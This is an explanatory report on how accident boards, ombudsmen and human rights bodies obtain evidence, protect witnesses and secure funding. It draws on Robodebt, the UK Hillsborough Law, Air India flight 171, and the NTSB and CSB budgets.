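Some tests, such as cutting open a cracked part, damage the evidence and can't be repeated, so it matters who controls them. American law therefore lets the NTSB alone decide who carries out a test, what kind it is and who may watch. For an ombudsman, the equivalent is often testing a calculation. With access to a benefits system, staff could enter an invented claimant's details and check whether the result matched the law.

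None of these bodies can imprison anyone on its own authority. The NTSB has to ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can treat continued refusal as contempt. Whether a penalty deters anyone also depends on how easily a prosecutor can prove intent. Intent is harder to prove when an official leaves a document out of a bundle than when someone hides an engine part, because the official can claim to have overlooked the document.

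### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated system that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission, the system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

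Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging would assign A$1,000 of income to every fortnight of the year. Because the claimant had truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, the system would count A$13,000 as undeclared income. Claimants then had to disprove such findings, sometimes with payslips from years before, and those who could not received a demand for repayment.

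After many complaints in 2016, the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, opened an own-motion investigation in January 2017. His office could request documents, with no legal penalty for an incomplete answer, or issue a formal notice, which it was a crime to defy. Staff could also enter a department's premises at an agreed time, but the department did not have to give them facilities, and they had no clear right to search its computer systems. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Chapter 1*, the main part of its report on the later reforms, the office issued no formal notices. It assumed that public servants would answer in good faith.

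In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. On 16 January 2017, a group of officials led by Serena Wilson of DSS met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention this advice. The same day, a colleague asked a department lawyer whether averaging could be lawful as a last resort. The lawyer later recalled a conversation about needing to find a legal basis for it. The advice, given eight days after the meeting, was that it could be lawful. It consisted of a few general sentences and did not consider where the income data came from.

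DSS left the 2014 advice out of its first written response. After a second request, it sent both pieces of advice and said that the earlier one concerned a different proposal, which DHS had since revised. DSS withheld the instructions given to the 2014 lawyers, which would have shown that this explanation was false. When the Ombudsman's staff shared an outline of their report, a DHS official told colleagues that they could "effectively co-write" it, because the office was so short of time that it would copy and paste the department's wording.

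Letting an organisation comment on a draft is normal and fair, since it may catch mistakes. But in this case, some of the people answering the Ombudsman had designed the scheme, according to *Reflections on 2023* by the National Health Practitioner Ombudsman, another Australian complaints office.

The final report, in April 2017, criticised parts of the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful. An earlier draft had questioned whether averaging was legal. The New Daily (2023) reported that the final version dropped those questions and that the government then used the report to defend the scheme. The system stayed in use until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law.

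In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found that the departments had set out to deceive the Ombudsman. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office, finding that the 2017 report had lent the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times. It found that Glenn should have had doubts about the law and sought outside legal advice. Glenn accepted in evidence that he should have referred the department to the appeals tribunal.

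So weak powers explain only part of the failure. The office could have issued a formal notice at any time, which would have made it riskier to omit the 2014 advice. But by the end it had that advice, and its staff did not fully believe the explanation that came with it. It could have hired an independent lawyer without the departments' cooperation. It had enough evidence to raise the alarm, though not enough to prove that anyone had lied.

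### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman, two of which led to a new Act that took effect on 15 February 2025. According to Fellows, investigators no longer have to agree a time before they enter premises, and they have an explicit right to copy what they find. They can also search records remotely. Anyone who fails to give them reasonable facilities and assistance commits an offence. Agency heads and staff must use their "best endeavours" to help the Ombudsman in all its work, including preliminary inquiries and checks on whether an agency has carried out a recommendation.

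Formal notices and polite requests both require the investigator to know roughly what to ask for. Remote access deals with this weakness. The taxation ombudsman, who gained the same power, told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that the office may not request relevant documents because it doesn't know they exist. With remote access in 2017, an investigator searching the legal files at DSS might have found the instructions behind the 2014 advice and seen within an hour that the department's explanation was false.

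How well this works will depend on who decides what is relevant. In its explanatory memorandum, the government expected agencies to partition their systems so that investigators could see only material relevant to the case. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, objected that after Robodebt his office must decide what is relevant. He is surely right, because an agency that chooses what investigators can see regains much of the control the Act was meant to remove. An agency can also refuse remote access on security grounds, although investigators may then inspect the records in person.

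Civil Liberties Australia, a campaigning group, called the changes piecemeal because they do not give the Ombudsman power to settle complaints or guarantee that the Ombudsman will be tough. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the changes were one small step among several, including a new appeals tribunal. Both points seem fair. The office had doubts in 2017 but did not act on them, and no statute could have made it do so.

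Punishing people who mislead investigators has proved much harder than getting access to evidence. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator may therefore have to give up the chance of a conviction to make someone talk.

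### The duty of candour

A duty of candour requires people to volunteer relevant facts that an investigator has not asked about, whereas a power of compulsion only makes them answer what the investigator asks. Australia's "best endeavours" rule partly imposes such a duty, and the British government has proposed a more precise version with criminal penalties.

The bill is popularly called the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 crush at a football stadium in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police blamed the fans, but in 2012 an independent panel found that officers had covered up their own mistakes (Lawless, 2026, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). In 2016 an inquest jury concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

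The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) divide the duty into two stages:

- Public authorities and officials must tell an inquiry or inquest, without waiting for a request, if their own acts may be relevant or they hold relevant information. The head of the inquiry can limit this stage, since thousands of bodies might otherwise write in.
- Once the inquiry directs them to assist, they must provide the information, point out what is especially significant and correct any errors or omissions. Authorities must normally also state their own position on the events. They must act quickly and without favouring their own interests.

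The person in charge of an authority must take all reasonable steps to make sure that it complies with the duty. The duty can also apply to private firms if they had health and safety responsibilities in the incident or supplied a public service that significantly affected the public. Deliberately obstructing an inquiry by breaching the duty carries up to two years in prison, and at the second stage recklessness is enough.

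These rules would have applied to much of what happened in Australia. The DSS officials would have had to produce the 2014 advice at the start, draw attention to it and correct the false explanation. But a prosecutor would still have had to prove intent or recklessness, and that sort of proof was missing in Wilson's case. The duty may do more good by giving junior officials a legal reason to refuse when a manager asks them to leave something out.

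Disagreement over the intelligence services delayed the bill. In committee hearings recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1*, Pete Weatherby, a lawyer who had worked with bereaved families, said that MI5, the domestic security service, had given a false account to the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. The government eventually agreed that the bill would cover the services, but under a special procedure. An officer with secret information must normally give it to the head of the service, who must pass it to the inquiry unless someone applies to restrict its disclosure or asks ministers to convert the inquiry into one with statutory powers. The procedure protects secrets, but it makes the head of the service the person best placed to stop the disclosure of documents that would embarrass it.

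The duty would apply at first to public inquiries and to inquests and their equivalents. Ministers could extend it by regulation. *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, a summary of the debate by the MP Vaz, lists police misconduct, serious healthcare incidents and important ombudsman investigations among the areas they plan to add. Until they do, the duty would not apply to an ombudsman's investigation of a British case like Robodebt.

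The bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in September 2025, and the House of Commons passed it in July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the House of Lords, according to the UK Parliament's page *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. In its briefing *Hillsborough Law*, the law firm Weightmans expected the bill to become law in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Whether investigators need compulsion

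Robodebt is good evidence for giving investigators powers of compulsion, but the panel that exposed the Hillsborough cover-up succeeded without them. More than 80 organisations gave it documents, which it used to establish that police had altered officers' statements. However, the panel worked two decades after the disaster, and the government had set it up to oversee full disclosure by public bodies. Few investigators can count on that much political support. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, had no subpoena power and no promise of full disclosure from the companies it studied.

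A stronger argument for cooperation is that it produces evidence investigators would not know to request in a subpoena. An engineer who wants to help will explain why a figure looks odd or mention a similar failure on another aircraft. The same engineer, summoned under threat of punishment and sitting beside a lawyer, will probably answer only what is asked. For this reason, the NTSB relies on manufacturers' expertise and keeps its subpoenas in reserve.

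The power to compel evidence can encourage cooperation even when nobody uses it. At the Senate hearing in March 2024, Homendy complained that after two months Boeing had still not named the 25 people on the team that worked on the doors. Within hours, the company said it had supplied the full list. The board had not issued a subpoena, but Boeing knew that it could. Public embarrassment in front of senators may have mattered just as much, and one case is not enough to separate the two effects.

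The Ombudsman's formal notices also went unused in 2017, and they deterred nobody. A threat works only if people expect to be caught. If an official thinks prosecution would be 20 times worse than the embarrassment a document would cause, hiding the document is in the official's interest as long as the chance of discovery is below one in 20. A formal notice increases the penalty but does little to increase the chance of discovery when the investigator does not know that the document exists. Direct access to records increases that chance.

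On this reasoning, the most valuable power in a case like Robodebt is the power to search, and a body that holds it should use it occasionally even when it suspects nothing. Both Australian ombudsmen told the Senate committee that they expected to use remote access rarely, and the taxation ombudsman only in exceptional circumstances. That restraint keeps relations with agencies friendly, but an agency that hides something well enough to avoid suspicion is unlikely to be searched. The Ombudsman could instead pick a small random sample of investigations and compare what each agency sent with what its files contain. These checks would take a little of honest agencies' time, but would stop dishonest ones from assuming that an incomplete answer would go unnoticed.

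## Finding causes and assigning blame

Investigators need a pilot's own account to learn what the pilot believed when a warning light came on, because an organisation's files show only what people wrote down. A pilot who expects to be prosecuted may say nothing, so accident boards try to remove this fear by leaving liability to others. Ombudsmen and national human rights institutions cannot do the same, because judging conduct is a large part of their work.

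### Fault, violations and causes

A public office owes a complainant an apology or money only if it did something wrong, so an ombudsman has to either find fault or reject the complaint. A national human rights institution (NHRI) finds a violation when the state has failed to do what human rights law requires. Komnas HAM could not have reported honestly on the killings at Liquiçá without saying that soldiers had acted unlawfully.

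An accident board needs to know what to change to prevent another accident, which is a separate question from who did wrong. A tired controller who misreads a display may cause a collision without deserving blame, while a pilot with an expired licence is at fault but may have had nothing to do with the engine failure that caused the crash. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and adds that identifying one does not imply liability.

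Even so, a board's findings often sound like blame. Most readers of the NTSB's finding on flight 1282 will have concluded that Boeing was at fault, although the board did not decide whether Boeing owed damages or had committed a crime. A "no blame" investigation can therefore still criticize a company, but it does not decide the legal consequences.

### The argument for separation

The argument for keeping witnesses' statements to a board away from courts and employers has three premises: people disclose more when disclosure cannot hurt them, fuller disclosure leads to better findings about causes, and better findings prevent more harm than punishment would. If all three are true, the law should protect these statements, even if a few guilty people escape punishment as a result.

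ICAO assumes, without offering data, that witnesses will hold back if their statements can be used against them. Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment when they reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to immunity. Most of the reports also concerned near misses, and a controller has far more to lose by talking after people have died.

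Investigators believe that fear keeps people from talking to them. In the Senate, the NTSB's chair demanded the names of 25 Boeing workers. A week later, she wrote to senators that the attention to individual front-line employees might discourage them from speaking to her staff.

American practice is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The NTSB publishes many of its interview records. *Accessibility of investigation records from the aircraft accident at Bijlmermeer* (Choi and Truxal, 2024) quotes an official American statement that US courts do not consider the effect on future investigations when they decide whether to release protected information. Witnesses might say more under stricter rules, but the board clearly learns enough from them to find causes. Countries differ enough to allow a proper comparison. A presentation on SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety website,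 put implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit recordings at 49%.

Immunity from legal penalties removes only one of the reasons people withhold information. The officials who withheld legal advice about Robodebt were protecting a policy their ministers wanted, and a promise not to blame anyone would probably not have changed their minds.

The second premise, that disclosure improves findings, is most plausible when investigators want to know why someone acted. A flight recorder can show that a lever moved, but not what the pilot thought it would do. Boeing had no record of the work on flight 1282's door plug, so investigators depended heavily on what factory staff remembered. But even fully protected witnesses can misremember or lie, and the secrecy that encourages them to talk also stops outsiders from checking how investigators interpreted their evidence.

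In 2021 a US appeals court ruled on a request by Tony Jobe, a lawyer, for the NTSB's communications with the operator and manufacturers of a sightseeing helicopter that had crashed in Hawaii. According to Choi and Truxal, the majority held that the board could treat the firms' representatives as its consultants, whose messages may be exempt from disclosure, because publicity would discourage frank technical advice. Judge James Ho dissented because these people worked for the companies under investigation. His objection has merit, since outsiders have most reason to check advice from a firm with a stake in the finding, even when that advice is indispensable.

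The case for prevention over punishment is that an honest mistake usually has causes that remain after the person who made it is gone. If an airline dismisses a pilot who confused two identical switches, the next pilot will face the same switches, whereas a redesign protects everyone who flies that aircraft. Punishing pilots for errors also adds little deterrence, since they are already risking their own lives. The argument is much weaker for a company that knowingly saves money on safety, because the people who make that decision are not on the aircraft. The prospect of paying damages may also persuade such a company to adopt a board's recommendations.

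The law can have both investigations and prosecutions, so a particular protection should be judged by how much each gains or loses from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that protecting witness statements raises a board's chance of finding the true cause from 80% to 85%, and that each cause found prevents ten deaths. Protection then saves half a life per accident on average. Suppose also that every accident leads to a prosecution, and that protection makes one in ten of them fail. Protection is still worthwhile unless a successful prosecution prevents more than five deaths. Convicting a pilot for a mistake is unlikely to do that, though convicting a manufacturer that hid a defect might. This calculation leaves out the value of justice, which matters to bereaved families even when it prevents nothing.

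### Just culture

Under aviation's principle of just culture, organisations protect people who make honest errors, but not those who are reckless or mean to do harm. EU law, as quoted by Choi and Truxal, rules out punishing people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

A nurse who confuses two near-identical vials has made an honest error, and the useful response is to change the packaging. A nurse who skips a compulsory check every night to save time, despite two warnings, is closer to recklessness. Many cases fall in between, such as when most of the ward skips the check because there are too few staff to do it. For such cases, the psychologist James Reason popularised the test of whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the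 individual will achieve little, and investigators should examine the managers who let the habit spread.

Just culture covers how employers and regulators treat conduct, whereas evidence protection covers how they may use a statement. One can apply without the other. For example, prosecutors may charge a reckless pilot but have to build the case without what the pilot told the accident board.

Just culture also requires somebody to decide which acts were reckless, and an accident board cannot do so without judging blame. Witnesses know that this decision is still to come, so just culture reassures people who made small, obvious slips but does much less for someone who fears having been grossly negligent, and that person may know the most about a disaster.

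### Protected evidence

According to ICAO, Annex 13's rule on protected records covers cockpit recordings, witness statements, communications between people operating the aircraft, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, investigators' opinions and draft reports. Cockpit recordings are protected from the moment of the accident, whoever holds them. The other records are protected only while the board holds them, so police can still ask an airline for its own copy or interview a witness themselves. The rule does not cover the flight data recorder, which logs readings such as speed and engine power.

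A designated authority, often a court, decides whether to release a record by applying what ICAO calls a balancing test. The authority identifies the public interest in disclosure, such as a fair trial, and checks whether the rule covers the record. If the same information is available from its original source, the applicant should get it there. If not, the authority weighs the benefit of disclosure against the likely harm to investigations at home and abroad. It must never release cockpit audio to the public, but investigators can print the relevant parts of a transcript in their final report.

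That report is public, and a lawyer will want to show it to a jury, but under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB board report may be evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The ban does not cover the factual reports that individual investigators write, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a federal court struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. A family suing a manufacturer can therefore use the investigators' measurements, but must pay its own expert to explain what they mean.

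English courts have been less strict. In *Rogers v Hoyle*, they allowed the family of a passenger who died in a vintage aircraft to use the official accident report in their claim against the pilot. ICAO cites this as a case where legislation could have limited such use.

England's health safety investigator has stronger protection than its air accident investigators, under a regime called "safe space". The Health and Care Act 2022 makes it an offence to disclose protected material that the investigator holds, including what staff say in interviews. The investigator may pass on information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone who wants the material for legal proceedings needs an order from the High Court, which must consider whether disclosure would deter people from speaking in future. Patients can still get their medical notes from the hospital. The investigator's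 planned move into the regulator could affect how far staff trust these protections.

These protections also limit what journalists can find out, so the public has to rely largely on the investigators' own account. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the broadcaster RTL, which had asked the Dutch government for information about the aircraft destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. According to Choi and Truxal, the court accepted that confidentiality restricted freedom of information but found that aviation safety justified the restriction.

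### When prosecutors want the same evidence

Police and accident investigators may both investigate a serious air crash. Under Annex 13, the state must keep the two inquiries separate but coordinated. They usually share physical evidence. If they disagree about who should hold the flight recorders, ICAO suggests that a judicial official take them to the laboratory and keep custody while technicians read them. Interviews are harder to share, and the police conduct their own, in which a suspect can have a lawyer and refuse to answer. In the United States, the NTSB gives up its lead role to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that the accident may have been a deliberate crime.

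British courts have ruled on what prosecutors may obtain from accident investigators. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham air show, killing 11 people. The pilot survived, and Sussex police asked the High Court for his statements to investigators and for film from cameras in the cockpit. The court refused to release the statements, because he had made them to improve safety, and told the police to conduct their own interviews. It released the film because the cameras had been installed for leisure and commercial reasons. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2019.

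A coroner later asked for the film and other material so that the inquest could examine the causes again. The court refused because it found no credible evidence that the original investigation was deficient. Requiring such evidence is a sensible way to prevent endless reinvestigation, but it may be hard to show that an investigation was deficient without seeing the material it relied on.

Scottish prosecutors obtained a more sensitive record, the cockpit voice recording from a helicopter that came down in the sea near Sumburgh in Shetland in 2013. The helicopter was carrying oil and gas workers, and four passengers died. When the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, asked for the recording, the crew and the pilots' union objected. The transport secretary worried that pilots would start erasing recordings after incidents if the public could hear them. Lord Jones ordered the release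 in 2015, subject to conditions.

Investigators could test the fear about erased recordings by counting how often recordings go missing before and after such an order. That fear was also about publication, whereas the judge was giving the recording to prosecutors under restrictions. Pilots might accept limited use in a criminal inquiry more readily than hearing a colleague's last words on the news. But if judges routinely grant such orders, investigators can no longer honestly tell witnesses that their evidence is protected from disclosure.

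Courts in one country may also order the disclosure of documents that another country's law protects. After a Singapore Airlines aircraft crashed in Taipei in 2000, passengers and relatives sued in the United States. The airline cited Singapore's secrecy law and the Chicago Convention to resist handing over documents. Choi and Truxal report that the American court weighed the effect of disclosure on future investigations, but still ordered the airline to produce some of the documents.

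### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed into a medical college hostel seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), an office attached to the civil aviation ministry, published a preliminary report a month later. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) recounts that both engines had lost power because their fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked why the other had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The bureau did not say which pilot asked the question or why the switches had moved.

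The two main theories are that a pilot moved the switches and that an electrical or systems failure was responsible. In February 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, citing sources in Western aviation agencies, reported that the Indian investigators were preparing to describe the act as "almost certainly" intentional. The bureau replied that it had reached no final conclusions (Hindustan Times, *‘No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe’*). In a letter on 30 November, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau to examine an electrical fire aboard the same aircraft in January 2022, but said the fire might have nothing to do with the crash (The New Indian Express, *Ahmedabad plane crash probe*, 2026).

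The captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, died in the crash. His 91-year-old father, Pushkaraj, and the pilots' federation asked India's Supreme Court for a court-monitored inquiry led by a retired judge. The father alleges that bureau officials came to his home and implied that his son had cut off the fuel, as Outlook India's *Air India Crash Probe 'At Fag End,' Centre Tells Supreme Court* reported. The court has said that the preliminary report did not blame the captain, and that it will look at the bureau's result before deciding whether a court of inquiry is necessary.

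The final report was still unpublished by 1 December 2026 and had no release date, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026). The bureau had promised the court a draft in the first week of October. On 18 November the government said the investigation was nearly over, and the judges adjourned the case for two weeks. Other participating countries are entitled to comment on the draft, and the government expected this step to take 30 to 60 days.

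The government argues that a second inquiry would breach Annex 13, because accident investigations exist only to prevent accidents and the bureau is the sole investigating authority (Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court*). This is a good argument against letting a judge direct the bureau's technical work, but a poor one against a separate inquiry into responsibility. Annex 13 requires states to keep judicial proceedings apart from the investigation, so it allows for such proceedings, and ICAO recommends a separate investigation as one way to keep the accident report out of legal disputes.

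The bureau also told the court that India's rules impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). Annex 13 is less strict, since it forbids public release of the audio but allows a designated authority to approve other uses. A judge could hear the recording in private without releasing it to the public.

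The case is particularly hard for the no-blame principle. If a pilot cut off the fuel deliberately, investigators cannot state the cause without accusing someone. Both pilots are dead, so protection can no longer encourage them to talk, although it may still matter to others. The bureau has conducted a psychological autopsy, which attempts to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind. This usually relies on relatives and colleagues, and relatives who believe that investigators want to blame the pilot have good reason to say as little as possible.

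The preliminary report also revealed part of the cockpit exchange, which started a worldwide argument but was not enough to settle it. When a pilots' union in New Zealand complained that investigators had published part of a cockpit transcript, the privacy commissioner rejected the complaint, accepting that the transcript was essential evidence for the findings. The Indian bureau could likewise publish the words that support its findings in its final report. If it blames a pilot and withholds the words it relies on, the captain's father will have little reason to believe the finding, however sound the analysis.

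### Families who want responsibility named

Bereaved families may accept that an accident board exists to prevent future crashes and still want to know who caused the one that killed their relatives. A finding about inadequate procedures can sound to them like a way of sparing the people who failed to follow or improve those procedures, and the goal of prevention does not fully answer that complaint.

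The usual reply is that another process can name those responsible. In England and Wales, an inquest establishes how someone died and can conclude that the killing was unlawful, while the civil and criminal courts decide liability. Shoreham is good evidence that this can work. The coroner did not get the cockpit film, but concluded in 2022 that the 11 victims had been unlawfully killed. A jury had acquitted the pilot in 2019, partly because a criminal trial requires much stronger proof than an inquest.

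That conclusion came seven years after the crash. The public inquiry into the Sumburgh deaths, which found that the crew had failed to monitor their instruments properly, also took seven years. In both cases the accident investigators had published their findings long before. A separate process can also end without sanction. Choi and Truxal note that British prosecutors may be able to do little if a manufacturer is based abroad.

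A government that tells families to seek accountability outside the accident board should therefore make sure that a second inquiry can provide it. That inquiry needs its own powers to obtain evidence and should start early, while witnesses still remember what happened. Families also need money for lawyers and experts, particularly where the law keeps the board's analysis out of court. The accident board can help by publishing its factual evidence promptly, because a court can use evidence of a missing bolt or a moved switch even if the board has not assigned blame.

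## Money, staff and technical expertise

Accident boards can publish evidence promptly only if they have enough people to collect and check it. An understaffed body has to turn cases away, delay them or look at each one less closely. Outsiders can see when a report is late, but they rarely learn that tests were skipped for lack of time.

### Caseloads and costs

The NTSB opens more than 1,300 domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 abroad, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, it spent $143.8 million and had the equivalent of 421 full-time staff, about half of whom (218) worked in the four offices that investigate accidents. Counting both domestic and foreign cases, that is roughly eight new cases a year for each person in those offices and about $82,000 of total spending per case.

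Individual cases differ greatly from these averages. A light aircraft that runs off a grass strip may take one investigator a few days, while a collision like the one near Washington occupies a large team for many months. The board cannot legally drop the small cases when a disaster happens, so some of them have to wait.

Staff numbers fell from 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 412 in June 2025, as people left during a federal hiring freeze, and had recovered only to 416 by the end of September. If 445 people could only just keep up with 1,750 new cases a year, all equally demanding, then 416 people would finish about 1,636, and the backlog would grow by about 114 a year. After three years, a new case would wait about two and a half months before anyone started work on it.

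The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents in the chemical industry, has a budget of $14 million and, according to TribLive, just over 40 employees. It can therefore investigate only the most serious accidents. Its investigations usually last six to 18 months. The board took about 15 months to publish its report on a June 2025 furnace explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*.

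Ombudsmen handle far more cases and spend much less time on most of them. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received more than 20,000 complaints and enquiries in 2024–25, and it has long aimed to decide nearly all its cases within a year. In 2023 it told councils that it had become more selective about which complaints it examined in detail so that it could make the best use of its resources. This is a reasonable way to ration staff time, but someone with a valid complaint about a smaller injustice may never get a finding.

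Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, a national human rights institution, has had about £17 million a year and roughly 200 staff in recent years. It runs a few large investigations and does not rule on individual complaints, so a figure for cases per investigator would mean little. Its investigation into antisemitism in the Labour Party took 17 months, from May 2019 to October 2020.

### What the NTSB requested and received

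| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | $150 million | $145 million |
| **2026** | $145 million | $145 million |
| **2027** | $187 million, including $42 million to move headquarters | Undecided; a House committee recommended $175 million, including $30 million for the move |

The NTSB received all the money it requested for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies (THUD) Appropriations for FY2026* (2026), but only because it had requested less. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) explains that the lower figure reflected the board's ability to hire during the administration's hiring freeze. Comparing a body's funding with its request can therefore make it look better funded than it is.

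For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended $12 million less than the request. The whole shortfall falls on the move to a new headquarters, which would also house the board's forensic laboratories. The recommendation for everything else matches the request, at $145 million. But the board had warned that it would have to cut safety staff significantly if it received no separate money for the move. Pay and benefits cost about $241,000 per full-time post, so $12 million would cover about 50 people for one year.

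None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Federal agencies are running largely on their 2026 budgets until 11 December, as the law firm Akin explains in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

Sometimes funding stops altogether. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, NTSB investigators were absent from more than 20 accidents they would normally have attended. The board did send a team to Louisville when a UPS cargo aircraft crashed there on 4 November 2025, during another shutdown that had begun in October.

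### Budgets as pressure

President Trump has proposed abolishing the CSB six times since 2017. Sherwood (2026) reports in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* that the White House called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" and said it duplicated the work of the federal environmental and workplace safety regulators. The board's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. Even if the regulators did, they would have a conflict of interest when their own inspections were at fault.

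Congress has not agreed to abolish the Chemical Safety Board. In its fiscal year 2026 budget, the White House proposed closing it by October 2025 (Chemistry World, *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*), and the board expected to start closing before then (AIHA, *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year*, 2025). In January 2026, both chambers instead voted by large majorities for a set of bills that gave the board $14 million (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The administration proposed abolition again for 2027, and a House subcommittee approved $8.2 million, a cut of more than 41%.

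On 26 May 2026, while that proposal was before Congress, a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. The CSB then had guaranteed funding for only four more months, less time than its investigations usually take. It investigated anyway, and in August reported that an inspection months before the rupture had found significant thinning of the tank's wall.

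The proposals do not appear to respond to any particular finding, since they began in 2017 and the White House objects to independent agencies in general. They can still do damage, because a good engineer may hesitate to join an agency that could close within a year, and a company under investigation has a reason to delay if the investigators may soon be gone. The White House has also left three of the board's five seats empty.

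The cuts at the EHRC are harder to interpret. The commission opened in 2007 with about £70 million a year, and around 2012 it lost about half its staff. Ministers had a legitimate reason to intervene, because auditors had qualified the commission's early accounts. Some of the jobs went because the government moved the commission's helpline to an outside contractor. But the commission had learned from helpline calls where discrimination was happening, and without them it had less information for deciding what to investigate.

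A government can cut a body's budget to punish criticism and call the cut a saving, and the size of the cut does not reveal the motive. It helps to compare the cut with those made to other public bodies, and the Venice Principles apply the same test to an ombudsman's budget. Many British public bodies had their budgets cut in those years, but few lost so large a share. That is grounds for suspicion, though a government that had no objection to a commission's findings might have made the same cut because the commission was poorly run.

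### Protecting the budget

If an investigating body sends its budget request directly to parliament, legislators can see what it thought it needed before ministers changed the figure. In New Zealand, a parliamentary committee recommends the ombudsman's budget. The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to send Congress a copy of any budget request it makes to the President, and forbids other officials to insist on reviewing the request first.

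In practice this protection has done little. The NTSB's letter to Congress with its 2027 budget request gave the President's figure and did not argue for a higher one. The CSB's brief *Budget Request FY 2027* presents the President's proposal to give the agency no funding. The leaders of both boards know that the White House claims the power to dismiss them, so they may not feel free to use their legal right to ask for more money.

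Multi-year funding would suit investigations better, since many of them last longer than a budget year. The NTSB asked for its relocation money to remain available until September 2031, yet it depends on an annual vote to pay its investigators. A three-year budget would let the CSB start a case knowing it could finish. But a low budget would also last three years, and legislators would have less power over a body that wasted its money. A separate reserve for major accidents, like the NTSB's emergency fund, deals with the unpredictable timing of disasters.

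### How the party system works

Even with a generous budget, an investigative body could not afford to employ a specialist in every aircraft, engine and control system. The NTSB's research and engineering office had 45 full-time staff in 2025 to cover all forms of transport. The people who know most about a Boeing aircraft work for Boeing or for the airlines that fly it, so the board gets their help by making their employers parties to the investigation.

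Federal regulations allow the investigator in charge to choose the parties. An organisation qualifies only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply suitable technical staff. After an airline crash, the parties are usually the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. Bereaved families cannot be parties, and no party may be represented by a lawyer or by anyone who also acts for claimants or insurers.

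The parties' specialists join the NTSB's working groups. They examine wreckage, attend interviews, study the data their group collects and check the group's factual notes. They may pass information to their employer if it is needed to prevent another accident, but they need the board's approval to release it to the public. NTSB staff then write the analysis without them, and the board's members vote on the cause. A party can submit its own written conclusions but has no part in that decision.

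The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules, but it may lose some cooperation by doing so. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists unpublished information about flight 1282 and speculated about the cause. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but stopped giving it the information investigators produced and barred it from questioning witnesses at the August hearing. Expelling Boeing would have been harsher, but investigators still needed its engineers to explain how the factory worked.

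Keeping the parties out of the analysis protects the findings less than it seems to, because they can influence the analysis before anyone starts writing it. A manufacturer's engineer does this by suggesting which valve to test or explaining why an odd reading is harmless. An NTSB investigator who knows the system less well may not notice that the engineer has left out another possibility.

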